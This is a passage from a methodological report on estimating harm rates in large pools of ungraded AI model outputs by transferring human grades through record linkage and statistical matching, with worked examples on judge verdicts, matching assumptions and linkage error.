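# Transferring human grades to ungraded AI outputs by record linkage and statistical matching

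## The two files, the questions and the assumptions

Record linkage and statistical matching are methods for combining two data files that have no identifier in common. Record linkage means deciding which records in the two files refer to the same unit, such as a person or document. Statistical matching, or data fusion, combines files about different units using the variables that both files contain. Binette and Steorts (2020), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, trace record linkage to a 1946 paper by Dunn on assembling each person's birth, marriage and death records. Newcombe and colleagues first did it by computer in 1959, linking 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records by names, initials and birthplaces. Statistical matching followed in the 1970s, and its users have included tax economists, statistical offices and media researchers.

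People who evaluate AI models now face the same kind of problem. They often have a small set of model outputs that people have graded and a much larger set that nobody has graded, with a few variables recorded in both. Transferring the grades to the larger set would save a lot of human labour. Whether evaluators can do this, and how wrong the result may be, depends on the question they want to answer and on assumptions that are easy to confuse with one another.

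### A running example

File A is the graded set and file B is the pool. Each output in file A has a human grade, *Y*, of 1 for harmful or 0 for not harmful. Both files contain shared variables, *X*, such as the output's topic, language or length, or the verdict of a judge (a language model that grades outputs automatically). File B may also contain a pool-only variable, *Z*, which never appears alongside a human grade. Here *Z* is whether the user complained.

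Suppose that the only shared variable is the judge's verdict, and that the counts are these:

| | Judge flagged | Judge did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded set (A), outputs | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Graded set (A), harmful | 200 | 10 | 210 |
| Pool (B), outputs | 3,000 | 97,000 | 100,000 |
| Pool (B), harmful | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The graders found harm in 40% of the flagged outputs and 2% of the unflagged ones, or 21% of the whole graded set. That 21% is not a valid estimate for the pool, because the evaluator deliberately sent flagged outputs to the graders, so flagged outputs make up half of file A but only 3% of file B.

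This is a realistic and fairly mild way to spend a grading budget. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of how reliably judges measure attacks on language models, had people label only outputs that an automatic judge had flagged in the main stage of its labelling. The paper's reason was that grading the rest would use up the money on responses that judge and human both consider safe.

A judge's sensitivity is the share of truly harmful outputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of truly harmless outputs that it leaves unflagged. The 40% and the 2% in the example are instead rates of harm among outputs given the same verdict.

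### Why no identifier joins the files

If both files had accurate serial numbers, matching their records would be trivial. D'Orazio, Di Zio and Scanu (2006), in *Statistical Matching for Categorical Data*, call that case merging and use "record linkage" when the matching variables may contain errors. Binette and Steorts give the usual reasons a serial number is missing, all of which occur with model outputs: privacy rules forbid it, the holders of the data cannot share it, or it never existed.

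Privacy is the most familiar reason for removing identifying details from records. For *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), 1,252 users donated 202,590 ChatGPT conversations. An automated pipeline stripped names, email addresses and access tokens from the records on arrival, then replaced names and places inside the messages with generic placeholders. Because the placeholders change the text, a word-for-word comparison with an unredacted copy of the same conversation can fail. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of chatbot conversations that users had shared publicly, has similar redactions and replaces user identifiers with cryptographic hashes, and its licence forbids de-anonymisation.

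Sometimes different organisations hold the two files. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) compared commercial transcripts with a public dataset, but kept the commercial transcripts private and put only aggregates, with no text or identifiers, in its analysis files. An outsider with grades for some of the commercial conversations would have no records to link them to.

The last reason applies only to generated text. An evaluator who has lost the original outputs, or never had them, may run the same prompts through the same model again. The new outputs are different units, so a grade for an old output is at best evidence about the new one. A language model draws each output from a probability distribution, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows that a harmful output can be rare for a given "safe" model and still turn up at the scale of deployment. Setting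 the temperature to 0 is supposed to make the model pick its most likely continuation every time, but it doesn't guarantee a repeat. The server in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) was not deterministic even at that setting.

### Same units or different units

Before choosing a method, the evaluator has to know how the two files are related. The standard distinction comes from *Some Statistical Problems in Merging Data Files* (Kadane, 1978). In the first case, the files describe the same people or objects, but errors in the shared variables make it hard to tell which records match. In the second, the files are random samples from one population, and the same person appears in both only by chance.

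Merging same-unit files is natural, since a correctly merged record describes something real. With different-unit files a computer will just as happily produce complete-looking records with *X*, *Y* and *Z* filled in, and those records describe nobody. Kadane's warning was that "information cannot be created by the merging process where none existed before." (Kadane also mentions an in-between case, lists that may or may not share individuals, and reserves the name record linkage for it. An evaluator who suspects that some of the graded outputs came out of the pool is in that position.)

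The running example does not fully fit either context. Even if the two files share no outputs, file A is not a random sample, because the evaluator chose its outputs by their verdicts. So the evaluator needs an assumption about selection that Kadane did not need, because his samples were random.

The argument about matching files that contain different units started with Okner (1972), *Constructing a New Data Base from Existing Microdata Sets*. To get household characteristics and detailed income in one file, Okner combined a survey of about 30,000 households with a separate sample of about 87,000 tax returns. Confidentiality rules at both agencies prevented matching by name, so Okner sorted the survey's taxpayers and the returns into 74 classes by marital status, age, number of exemptions and pattern of income. Each survey taxpayer was then given a return with similar income from the same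 class, for a total of 28,643 matches.

Christopher Sims objected, in a comment printed with the article, that the two samples held no information about how the tax-only variables related to the survey-only variables once the shared variables were held fixed. Okner had implicitly assumed that they were unrelated. Sims doubted this because capital gains, which only the tax file recorded, might well vary with education or with living in a city. Jon Peck, who had programmed the merge, replied that the shared variables included a good deal of demographic detail, so the assumption might not be so bad, depending on what one wanted from the merged file. Okner thought direct one-to-one linking was the only correct way to build such a file, and had used the merge because direct linking was not available.

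*Data Fusion* (Rässler, 2004) uses the terms "donor" and "recipient" for the records being matched. In Okner's merge, each tax return was a donor and each survey household a recipient. For an evaluator, the donor is a graded output and the recipient is a similar ungraded output that receives its grade.

### Three questions

An evaluator with two such files might be asking any of three things.

The evaluator uses record linkage to find which outputs in the two files are the same. The evaluator compares pairs of records field by field and scores each pair, usually with the weights that Fellegi and Sunter worked out in 1969. A correct link gives the pool output its own grade instead of one inferred from similar outputs, but linkage helps only with outputs that are in both files.

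*What share of the pool is harmful?* No output needs its own grade for this. The evaluator needs the make-up of the pool and the rate of harm for each kind of output:

$$P_B(Y=1)=\sum_x P_B(X=x)\,P(Y=1\mid X=x)$$

In the example, that is 0.03 × 0.40 + 0.97 × 0.02, or about 3.1%. Mass imputation is the same calculation for richer *X*. It fits a model of *Y* on the graded set and uses it to predict a grade for every output in the pool.

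*How is harm related to the pool-only variable?* For instance, do harmful outputs draw more complaints than harmless ones? To answer this, the evaluator needs *Y* and *Z* together, but no record contains both. D'Orazio and colleagues show that the evaluator can estimate only the distribution of *X*, that of *Y* given *X*, and that of *Z* given *X* from the two files. Many joint distributions agree with all three, and more data of the same kind will not show which one is correct.

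Sims's objection doesn't apply to the overall harmful share, because the formula for that share has no *Z* in it. The textbooks on statistical matching set up the problem with *Y* in one file and *Z* in the other, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the objection invalidates every transfer of grades.

Rässler makes a similar point by distinguishing four levels of validity for a fused file. At the weakest level, the fused file preserves the donor file's distribution of *Y* and the relation between *Y* and the shared variables. Preserving the joint distribution of all the variables is a stricter requirement, and recovering each unit's true value is a separate aim. In Rässler's illustration, 100 of 1,000 records have a true value of one. A fusion can produce exactly 100 ones, put every one of them on the wrong record, and still agree with the truth on 80% of records. An evaluator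 can therefore have a sound estimate of the pool's failure rate without having grounds to call a particular output harmful.

### Four assumptions with one name

Two things are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of them gives no further information about the other. Writers on linkage, survey samples, matching and judges each use the term for a different assumption. In the table, *M* stands for whether two records truly match, γ₁ to γₖ for whether they agree on each of *k* fields, *F* for the file an output belongs to, and *J*₁ to *J*ₖ for the verdicts of *k* judges.

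| Name used here | Statement | What needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Field independence | γ₁, …, γₖ are independent given *M* | Finding the same outputs, with the usual weights |
| Transportability | *Y* is independent of *F* given *X* | The harmful share of the pool |
| Conditional independence assumption (CIA) | *Y* is independent of *Z* given *X* | A single figure for how harm relates to *Z*, from these two files alone (with transportability) |
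| Judge independence | *J*₁, …, *J*ₖ are independent given *Y* | Working out judges' accuracy from their agreement, without human grades |

Field independence lets the analyst score each field separately and add up the scores. Binette and Steorts do not expect it to hold in practice, though they cite work in which ignoring the dependence did little harm when the fields distinguished records well. The assumption is about pairs of records, not about whether harmful outputs resemble harmless ones.

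Transportability requires outputs with the same *X* to have the same expected grade in both files. The method in *Combining Non-probability and Probability Survey Samples Through Mass Imputation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2018) relies on this assumption, but the paper reverses the file labels, so its file B holds the outcomes. *Data Integration in Causal Inference* (Shi, Pan and Miao, 2021) reserves the word for cases where the studied sample lies at least partly outside the target population. This report also uses it for graded sets drawn from the pool.

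In the running example, choosing outputs for grading by verdict does not break transportability, because the verdict is part of *X*. Choosing the nastiest-looking outputs *among* those the judge flagged would break it, and so would taking the graded outputs from a testing exercise with unusually hostile prompts. The 40% would then apply only to file A. Nobody could detect this from the graded set alone, because that would require grades for the pool.

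Besides transportability, the evaluator must assume overlap, meaning that every kind of output in the pool also occurs in the graded set. Kim and colleagues point out that this is easy to check when the shared variables are categories. A graded set made up entirely of flagged outputs, as in the labelling scheme of *A Coin Flip for Safety*, would leave the 97,000 unflagged outputs of the example with no donors. According to Shi and colleagues, a variable may lack overlap only if the analysis doesn't need it. For example, if no grader saw an output in Swahili, the evaluator has to assume that Swahili makes no difference to harm once the other shared variables are fixed.

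If nobody corrects for selection, a very large sample can be about as accurate as a small random one. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) works through a case from Meng in which three million people respond out of a population of 300 million. If the correlation between being in the sample and giving a certain answer is just 0.005, the raw average is about as accurate as one from 400 people chosen at random. The loss is far greater in the running example, where the raw rate from a thousand graded outputs is 21%. If the pool's true rate is 3.1%, that estimate is off by 17.9 percentage points. Grading one random output would give an estimate of 0% or 100%, with a root-mean-square error of 17.4 points. A random audit, in which humans grade outputs drawn from the pool with known probabilities, is attractive because random selection keeps the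 correlation tiny by design.

Sims pointed out that Okner was assuming the CIA. *Statistical matching using fractional imputation* describes the assumption as heavily used in practice, and the National Research Council's *Improving Information for Social Policy Decisions* (1991) calls its validity often untestable. It is hard to believe for the complaints in the example, since it would mean that, among outputs with the same verdict, users complain about harmful and harmless ones equally often. An evaluator could have excellent grounds for assuming transportability and none for assuming the CIA. The reverse can also happen, and then the evaluator still can't estimate the relation between harm and complaints in the pool, because the rates of harm don't carry over.

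The assumption that judges err independently goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979), who used it to estimate raters' error rates without knowing any true answers. If raters err independently, their agreement is evidence that they are right. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the assumption for language models because they share training text, benchmarks and alignment procedures, and so may share mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests that they do. Its panel of nine judges was worth about 2.18 independent ones, and all nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, when independent errors would be expected to produce less than one such item in the whole set. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case with three judges in which a method that assumes independence picks the opposite of the best available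 label, even though it has each judge's accuracy exactly right.

None of the three questions requires the judges to be independent when human grades are available. The evaluator can treat the panel's combined vote as another shared variable and use the graded set to estimate how often outputs with that vote are harmful. The 40% and the 2% are the same kind of estimate for a single judge.

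## Linking outputs that appear in both files

An evaluator who suspects that some of the graded outputs came from the pool has to search for them there using the fields that both files contain. Suppose these fields are the topic, a length band, the date and the opening sentence. Many outputs share a topic or a date, and any of the four fields may differ between two records of the same output. For example, a redaction can change the opening sentence, and two logging systems can record a late-night conversation under different dates.

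In *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), Fellegi and Sunter worked out how to weigh this kind of evidence, formalising what Newcombe had already been doing with birth and marriage records. The simplest version of their method, which assumes that fields are independent, was still the most widely used in 2011, according to Winkler's *Machine Learning and Record Linkage*.

### Scoring a pair

The evaluator takes one record from file A and one from file B and notes whether they agree on each field. A field's *m*-probability is the chance that it agrees when both records describe the same output; recording errors keep this below 1. Its *u*-probability is the chance that the field agrees when the records describe different outputs. Resnick, in *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm*, gives month of birth as an example. Two records of one person nearly always agree on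 it, while records of two different people agree about one time in twelve.

Agreement on a field multiplies the odds of a match by *m*/*u*, and disagreement multiplies them by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*). If field independence holds, the evaluator can simply multiply the ratios for all the fields together:

$$\text{odds of a match}=\text{prior odds}\times\prod_i\left(\frac{m_i}{u_i}\right)^{\gamma_i}\left(\frac{1-m_i}{1-u_i}\right)^{1-\gamma_i}$$

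where γᵢ is 1 if field *i* agrees and 0 if it doesn't. Here are some invented numbers for the four fields:

| Field | *m* | *u* | Ratio if it agrees | Ratio if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.98 | 0.05 | 19.6 | 0.021 |
| Length band | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 0.056 |
| Date | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 0.010 |
| Opening sentence | 0.97 | 0.002 | 485 | 0.030 |

Suppose all 1,000 graded outputs are in the pool of 100,000. If we pick one graded output and one pool output at random, the odds that they are the same output are about 1 to 100,000. If all four fields agree, the ratios multiply to about 8.9 million, so the odds become 89 to 1 and the probability of a match is 98.9%.

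Counting the expected matches gives the same answer. For each graded output, about five unrelated outputs in the pool will share its topic, length band and date by chance (100,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.01). Only 0.2% of those should also share its opening sentence, which leaves an average of 0.01 false matches per graded output. The true counterpart agrees on all four fields 89.4% of the time. So about 98.9% of the pairs that agree on all four fields are true matches (0.894 / 0.904).

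The probability depends heavily on the prior odds. If only a tenth of the graded outputs came from the pool, the same four agreements would give a probability of 90%.

### Link, possible link or non-link

Fellegi and Sunter's rule links a pair, rejects it, or marks it as a possible link for a person to review. The evaluator first chooses two tolerable error rates. The rate μ is the share of non-matching pairs that the rule links by mistake, and λ is the share of matching pairs that it rejects.

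The evaluator then sorts every pattern of agreement and disagreement by its overall ratio. Working down from the top, patterns count as links until their *u*-probabilities add up to μ. Working up from the bottom, they count as non-links until their *m*-probabilities add up to λ. The two stopping points are the thresholds, and everything between them is a possible link. (To hit the two rates exactly, the evaluator may have to decide at random for a pattern that sits on a threshold.)

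Four fields make sixteen patterns. These are the top five, with the number of pairs to expect among the 100 million that the two files can form:

| Pattern | Ratio | True matches | Non-matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 8,900,000 | 894 | 10 |
| Only length band disagrees | 52,000 | 47 | 90 |
| Only topic disagrees | 9,600 | 18 | 190 |
| Only date disagrees | 910 | 9 | 990 |
| Only opening sentence disagrees | 550 | 28 | 4,990 |

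An evaluator might link the pairs in the first row, reject those in the fifth row and below, and send those in the three rows in between to human reviewers. The reviewers would get 1,344 pairs, of which 74 are true matches. This approach would miss about 3.2% of the true matches.

Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule that uses the same comparisons and keeps to the same two error rates leaves fewer possible links than this kind of rule. The proof doesn't need the prior odds, because both error rates are conditional on whether the pair really matches.

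That independence from the prior odds can mislead, because the evaluator still needs them to know what share of the *links* are wrong. A μ of one in 100,000 allows about 1,000 false links among the nearly 100 million non-matching pairs here, as many as there are true matches. The theorem also assumes that *m* and *u* are known, but in practice somebody has to estimate them.

### Blocking and one-to-one links

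A computer can compare 100 million pairs, but two files of a million records each form a trillion pairs. Fellegi and Sunter reduce the number of comparisons by sorting both files into blocks and comparing only records in the same block. All other pairs become non-links without being examined. In the example, blocking on date cuts the work to about a million comparisons but misses the 1% of true matches whose dates disagree. A second pass that blocks on the opening sentence would recover most of those.

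Real losses can be much bigger than 1%. In *Matching and Record Linkage*, a 1993 chapter for survey statisticians, Winkler measured them on lists of petroleum sellers whose matches people had found by intensive hand review. One blocking rule, based on part of the postal code and the first four characters of the name, missed 45.5% of the matches. Adding a second rule reduced this to 15.1%, and a third reduced it to 3.7%. The fifth rule found only 16 more matches and brought in 4,363 more non-matching pairs. The matches in this test were also the easier ones, since their names and addresses were fairly similar.

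Free text needs a different kind of block, because two versions of a text may not share a first line or any other fixed part. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing language-model training data, uses MinHash. It breaks each text into overlapping runs of three characters and reduces the set of runs to a short list of numbers. The fraction of numbers on which two lists agree approximates how much the two sets overlap. The program then cuts each list into bands and compares only texts that agree on at least one whole band.

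If there are *b* bands of *r* numbers, and *s* is the proportion of the two texts' distinct runs that both contain, the chance that the pair gets compared is

$$1-(1-s^r)^b$$

*From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) reports settings of *b* = 7 and *r* = 3. With these settings, a pair that overlaps by 80% has a 99% chance of being compared, and a pair that overlaps by 50% has a 61% chance. These settings suit redacted files because replacing a name in a long answer changes only a few of the runs.

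Another gap in the basic method is that it judges every pair separately. As *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) points out, one record often ends up linked to several. Treating the pairs as unrelated is also logically inconsistent. *New Methods for Small Area Estimation with Linkage Uncertainty* (2017) explains that if record A₁ agrees with both B₁ and B₂, and A₂ agrees with B₁, then whether A₂ agrees with B₂ is often already determined.

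The usual fix, which goes back to Jaro in 1989, is to look for the best set of links in which each record appears at most once. Winkler found that this could dramatically improve census matching. A husband and wife at the same address have similar records, but the husband's record in one file matches his own record in the other file better than it matches his wife's, so the constraint removes the false link between husband and wife.

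It helps much less with identical model outputs. If three graded refusals and five pool refusals have the same wording, topic, length and date, many one-to-one arrangements have the same score, and the program has to choose among them arbitrarily.

### Estimating *m* and *u* without known matches

There is usually no set of known matches from which to count how often each field agrees. Fellegi and Sunter showed that with three independent fields, the observed frequencies of agreement give seven equations in seven unknowns. For more fields, the standard tool is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. *Using the EM Algorithm for Weight Computation in the Fellegi-Sunter Model* (Winkler, 2000) describes how to use it for record linkage.

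The analyst begins with guesses for every *m* and *u* and for *p*, the share of pairs that match. The first step uses these guesses to work out the probability *g*ⱼ that each pair *j* is a match:

$$g_j=\frac{p\prod_i m_i^{\gamma_{ij}}(1-m_i)^{1-\gamma_{ij}}}{p\prod_i m_i^{\gamma_{ij}}(1-m_i)^{1-\gamma_{ij}}+(1-p)\prod_i u_i^{\gamma_{ij}}(1-u_i)^{1-\gamma_{ij}}}$$

The second step treats those probabilities as fractional counts. A pair with *g* = 0.7 counts as seven-tenths of a match and three-tenths of a non-match. With *N* pairs in all, the new estimates are

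$$m_i=\frac{\sum_j g_j\gamma_{ij}}{\sum_j g_j},\qquad u_i=\frac{\sum_j(1-g_j)\gamma_{ij}}{\sum_j(1-g_j)},\qquad p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_j g_j$$

The analyst repeats the two steps until the numbers settle. It may seem odd that this works at all with no known matches. It works because true matches agree on many fields at once, far more often than coincidence would produce, so they stand out as a cluster. (Dawid and Skene's method for estimating raters' errors relies on the same idea.)

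The Census Bureau used EM for the 1990 census, with separate estimates for each of 457 regions. According to Winkler, the rate of false matches was 0.2% in extensive field checks. About 200 people spent three to six weeks on the doubtful cases. Doing the job mainly by hand had been projected to take 3,000 people six months, with up to 5% false matches.

However, the cluster that EM finds may not be the set of matches. Different starting guesses can lead to different answers, so Winkler recommends trying several. EM may also find a real division in the data other than the one between matches and non-matches. With names and addresses, it tended to separate pairs that shared an address from pairs that didn't. In a file full of chatbot refusals, it could separate pairs of refusals from all other pairs.

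The *u*-probabilities are easier to estimate because almost every pair is a non-match. Winkler notes that the rate of agreement among random pairs in such files is close enough to *u* for practical purposes.

### When fields agree for the same reason

The 98.9% in the example depends on the fields being independent, meaning that two different outputs with the same topic, length and date are no more likely than any other two to share an opening sentence.

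Suppose the opening sentence is a stock refusal, and 10% of the outputs that agree on the other three fields begin with it. The ratio for the opening sentence falls from 485 to 9.7, and the probability of a match falls to 64%. The five unrelated outputs that share the topic, length and date now produce 0.5 false candidates on average, instead of 0.01. An evaluator who used the original *u* would report a match probability of nearly 99% instead of 64%.

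The probability is too high for two reasons. First, a stock refusal is a common opening, so agreement on it is weak evidence. Fellegi and Sunter corrected for this by giving agreement on a rare surname more weight than agreement on a common one. But their correction uses only the value's overall frequency. If the refusal opens 3% of all outputs, the corrected probability is 86%, which is still far too high. The remaining error arises because the agreements are not independent. Refusals tend to be short and to cluster on certain topics, so outputs that agree on the opening tend to agree on length and topic as well.

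Fellegi and Sunter believed their method was "quite robust against departures from independence" if the files held enough identifying information to be worth linking. Later census work only partly supports this. Winkler's 1993 chapter reports that the departures were moderate among matches but "quite dramatic" among non-matches, such as husbands and wives at the same address. Models that assumed independence estimated error rates poorly on those files. In the comparison that Binette and Steorts cite, allowing for dependence improved accuracy when the fields distinguished records poorly, as they do with stock refusals.

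*Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016) notes that the data usually can't support an unrestricted model, which drops the independence assumption. With four fields, the sixteen patterns supply fifteen independent frequencies, but the unrestricted model has 31 unknowns. Assuming independence reduces the number of unknowns to nine.

Census researchers tried several compromises. One was to use EM to fit three classes instead of two, so that non-matches at the same address had their own class. For model outputs, the extra class would be different outputs that share stock text. Another was to add terms for particular combinations of fields. In the best-fitting model of this kind on Winkler's files, the combinations were chosen using knowledge of which pairs truly matched, which an evaluator usually doesn't have. A model with every three-way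 combination fitted badly unless the analyst also limited some of the probabilities, based on experience with similar files. With well-chosen limits, it did nearly as well as the model built with knowledge of the true matches.

Resnick tried a lighter correction that adjusts the odds of a match for each pair of fields that both agree. On simulated data, it raised the R² between predicted and actual match rates only from 0.968 to 0.974.

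If the pool lists each output only once, any two of its records are a non-match. Evaluators can therefore compare pool outputs with one another and directly count how often each full pattern of agreement occurs among non-matches, without assuming independence. They should do this separately for refusals and other outputs, because the graded set may contain a different mix of the two.

### How often models produce near-identical text

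How much of a pool causes this trouble depends on how repetitive the models are. The best-known measurement comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), in which each model answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. The answers were compared by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, and two Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

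Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this overstates the repetition. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated requests as their reference point, and such answers naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs passed 0.8 two or three times as often, so some of the effect remained. They also objected that nobody had measured how similar human answers would be. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites some evidence on this from Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' answers to standardised creativity tasks resembled one another substantially more than people's did.

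The dispute matters less for linkage than it may seem, because embedding similarity is a weak field for comparing outputs that answer the same prompt, whichever set of numbers is used. Its *m* can't exceed 1, so if different answers score above 0.8 at least 20% of the time, agreement can multiply the odds of a match by at most five. Jiang and colleagues also tried sampling settings meant to increase variety, and 61.2% of the pairs still scored above 0.8, which would limit the multiplier to 1.6.

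Refusals are even more uniform, at least in their openings. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) could usually detect a refusal within a few tokens (words or pieces of words) by checking the start of each answer against a list of known openings. They needed to add only 2 to 20 openings per model to a general list.

The rest of the refusal varies more from model to model. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 200 harmful requests from 16 models and found that 23% of the refusals gave no reason. The share was 92% for GPT-4o, and 68% and 77% for two Llama 3.1 models. These older models often used something close to a template. Most newer ones explained why the request was wrong, which probably makes their refusals easier to tell apart. Stock phrases also change over time. Apologies appeared in more than 90% of refusals from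 OpenAI and Anthropic models of early 2024, and in 0–4% by early 2026. An evaluator therefore can't reuse a *u* estimated on last year's models.

Prompts repeat as well. WildChat is a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that one prompt template accounts for 81,196 of them. When *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* removed near-duplicates with MinHash, the collection shrank from about 990,000 conversations to 520,000. How much it shrinks depends heavily on what counts as a duplicate. In a sample of 13,197 WildChat prompts, *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) flagged 5.81% as duplicates with exact matching and 31.32% with MinHash.

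Tools like CuratorKIT offer all three kinds of comparison (exact, MinHash and embedding), but they were built to remove duplicates and don't need to distinguish between copies, whereas linkage has to find the right one. Asking a language model whether two records describe the same output wouldn't solve this problem if the texts are identical. Its answer would be one more field, with an *m* and a *u* to estimate, and it would depend strongly on the other fields taken from the text.

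### What false links do to the results

A false link isn't always harmful. Two refusals that have the same wording and answer the same prompt deserve the same grade, whichever one the grader saw. A false link does harm when the evaluator uses it to connect the grade with something else in the pool record, such as whether the user complained.

Suppose that users complained about a quarter of the linked outputs. Of those, 10% are truly harmful, against 2% of the rest, so 4% are harmful overall. Now let 20% of the links be wrong, in a way that has nothing to do with harm or complaints. A wrong link brings in the grade of some other output, which is harmful 4% of the time. The evaluator will see

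$$0.8\times10\%+0.2\times4\%=8.8\%$$

among the outputs with complaints and, by the same calculation, 2.4% among the others. The gap has shrunk from 8 percentage points to 6.4, exactly in proportion to the share of wrong links. The overall rate is still 4%, so the evaluator can't spot the problem by checking the total.

Wrong links dilute some comparisons more than others. If linked records must agree on topic, even a wrong link brings in a grade from the same topic, so differences between topics remain. Complaints appear in only one file and can't be used for linking, so wrong links dilute comparisons between outputs with and without complaints.

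An evaluator who knows the share of wrong links can correct for them by dividing 6.4 by 0.8, the share of correct links, to recover the 8 points. Scheuren and Winkler developed a more general adjustment in 1993, which works in simple cases with one variable from each file. It needs accurate match probabilities, but dependence makes these inaccurate. Winkler remarked in 2011 that very few matching projects estimate their error rates. The obvious way to estimate them is to have people check a sample of links, but Resnick doubts that reviewers can do better than the score unless they have information that the score didn't use. If the outputs were identical refusals, the reviewers would be guessing. A useful check needs extra information, such as original serial numbers that survive for a batch of outputs.

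Linking only distinctive texts reduces false links but makes the linked outputs unrepresentative. For example, if half of the outputs in both files are harmless stock refusals and 8% of the others are harmful, the true rate of harmful outputs is 4%. If the evaluator leaves all the refusals unlinked, the rate among linked outputs is 8%.

Linking can also expose the people who wrote the prompts. Linking a redacted conversation to an unredacted copy restores the names. Conversations without names can still be grouped by author, and a person's conversations together may reveal more than any one of them. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* grouped WildChat conversations this way, using hashed internet addresses and browser request headers. Some licences, such as ShareChat's, forbid de-anonymisation, so an evaluator should check the terms of both files before linking them.

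## Choosing the variables to match on

When a pool output has no graded counterpart to link to, the evaluator has to use the grades of similar outputs, and the shared variables determine which outputs count as similar.

### What a matching variable has to do

A matching variable must mean the same thing in both files. Kim and colleagues add that the shared variables, taken together, should account for how units got into the file that has the outcomes and should help to predict the outcome.

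Leaving out a variable causes bias when it does both of these things. Suppose the flagged outputs in the running example are all about either weapons or medicine:

| | Weapons | Medicine | All flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded set, outputs | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Graded set, harmful | 180 (45%) | 20 (20%) | 200 (40%) |
| Pool, outputs | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

An evaluator who matches on the verdict alone will estimate that 40% of the pool's flagged outputs, or 1,200, are harmful. Matching on topic as well lowers the estimate to 850, with 450 about weapons and 400 about medicine. The first estimate is too high because the graders mostly saw outputs about weapons, where flagged outputs are more often harmful, while most of the pool's flagged outputs are about medicine. The evaluator could ignore topic without biasing the estimate if both topics had the same rate of harm or both files had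 the same mix of topics.

Kim and colleagues give a real example from a Pew Research Centre survey of 9,301 people recruited through web panels. In the raw data, 21.0% of respondents took part in school groups. Matching to the US population on age, race, education and similar variables hardly changed this figure (20.6%), but adding household income and whether people volunteered cut it to 13.4%. Volunteers made up 51% of the web panels but only 25% of the Current Population Survey, the large government survey that supplied the population figures.

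Nobody knows the true share, so the lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate. If the two surveys asked about volunteering in different ways, part of the gap between 51% and 25% comes from the wording, and the correction is too large.

Kim and colleagues also tried dropping variables that barely predicted the outcome. The estimates changed little, and their estimated variance fell every time. An evaluator can therefore leave out a variable that affects only which outputs the graders saw. But with only 210 harmful outputs in the graded set, a variable can predict harm and still fail a significance test.

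### Making the variables mean the same thing

Two files often record the same fact differently. *Multidimensional well-being of US households at a fine spatial scale* (2023), which adds information from other household surveys to the American Community Survey, uses the term "harmonisation" for reconciling them. Some pairs of variables already agree. In others, several categories in one survey correspond to a single category in the other, or the analyst has to cut a number into bands to fit the other survey's categories. For example, if the graded set records language only as "English" or "other" and the ungraded pool records forty languages, the evaluator has to group those forty into the same two categories.

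Evaluators have an advantage over survey statisticians when both files contain the text of the outputs, because they can ignore the recorded labels and compute new ones by running the same program on both files. This doesn't work for facts that aren't in the text, such as the date, and redaction can make the program's results differ between the files.

A common check is to compare a variable's distribution in the two files. *Estimating Negative Income Distributions via Data Fusion with Vine Copula-based Imputation* (2026), which combines survey and tax data, chose two income variables this way and added age and education. The check makes sense if both files represent the same population, because a difference then suggests that the variable's definitions differ. It would mislead the evaluator in the running example. The judge flagged half of file A and 3% of file B, so the evaluator would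 discard the judge's verdict, the variable that explains the selection. A better check would be to apply both files' recording procedures to the same few hundred outputs and see whether the results agree.

### Candidates for a file of model outputs

Metadata such as language, length, date and model version take almost no effort to collect. Many take only a few values, so the evaluator can quickly see which kinds of output have no graded examples. They also often explain why some outputs were graded and others weren't, for instance if the graders read only English. But they tend to be poor predictors of the grade, since a harmful answer and a harmless one can easily have the same language, length and date.

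Counts of words and word pairs reflect the content more closely, and a program can compute them identically in both files. But there are thousands of them, and most have nothing to do with harm. Embeddings are shorter, with hundreds or thousands of numbers per text, and they can place two paraphrases close together even if the texts share few words. That makes them convenient for finding a nearest donor. However, it is hard to tell what any one number measures, and two texts with similar embeddings can deserve different grades.

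The evaluator can also have a language model answer narrow questions about each output, such as whether it gives quantities or step-by-step instructions. These rubric items can target exactly what the graders look for. The same model must score both files with the same instructions, because an updated model may apply a different standard. (A judge's overall verdict is a rubric item too, with problems of its own.)

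A sensible starting set is the variables that determined which outputs the graders saw, plus a few rubric items. Even a short list can be too long for exact matching, because twelve yes-or-no items have 4,096 possible combinations and the graded set has only 1,000 outputs.

### Why more variables are not simply better

The more variables two outputs agree on, the more plausible it is that they have the same expected grade. But matching on more variables also makes it harder to find two outputs that agree on all of them.

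Suppose the evaluator places every output in a space with one dimension per variable and looks for the nearest graded output. The number of graded outputs within a distance *r* is roughly proportional to *nr*ᵈ, where *n* is the size of the graded set and *d* the number of dimensions. To expect one donor, the evaluator has to search out to a distance of about

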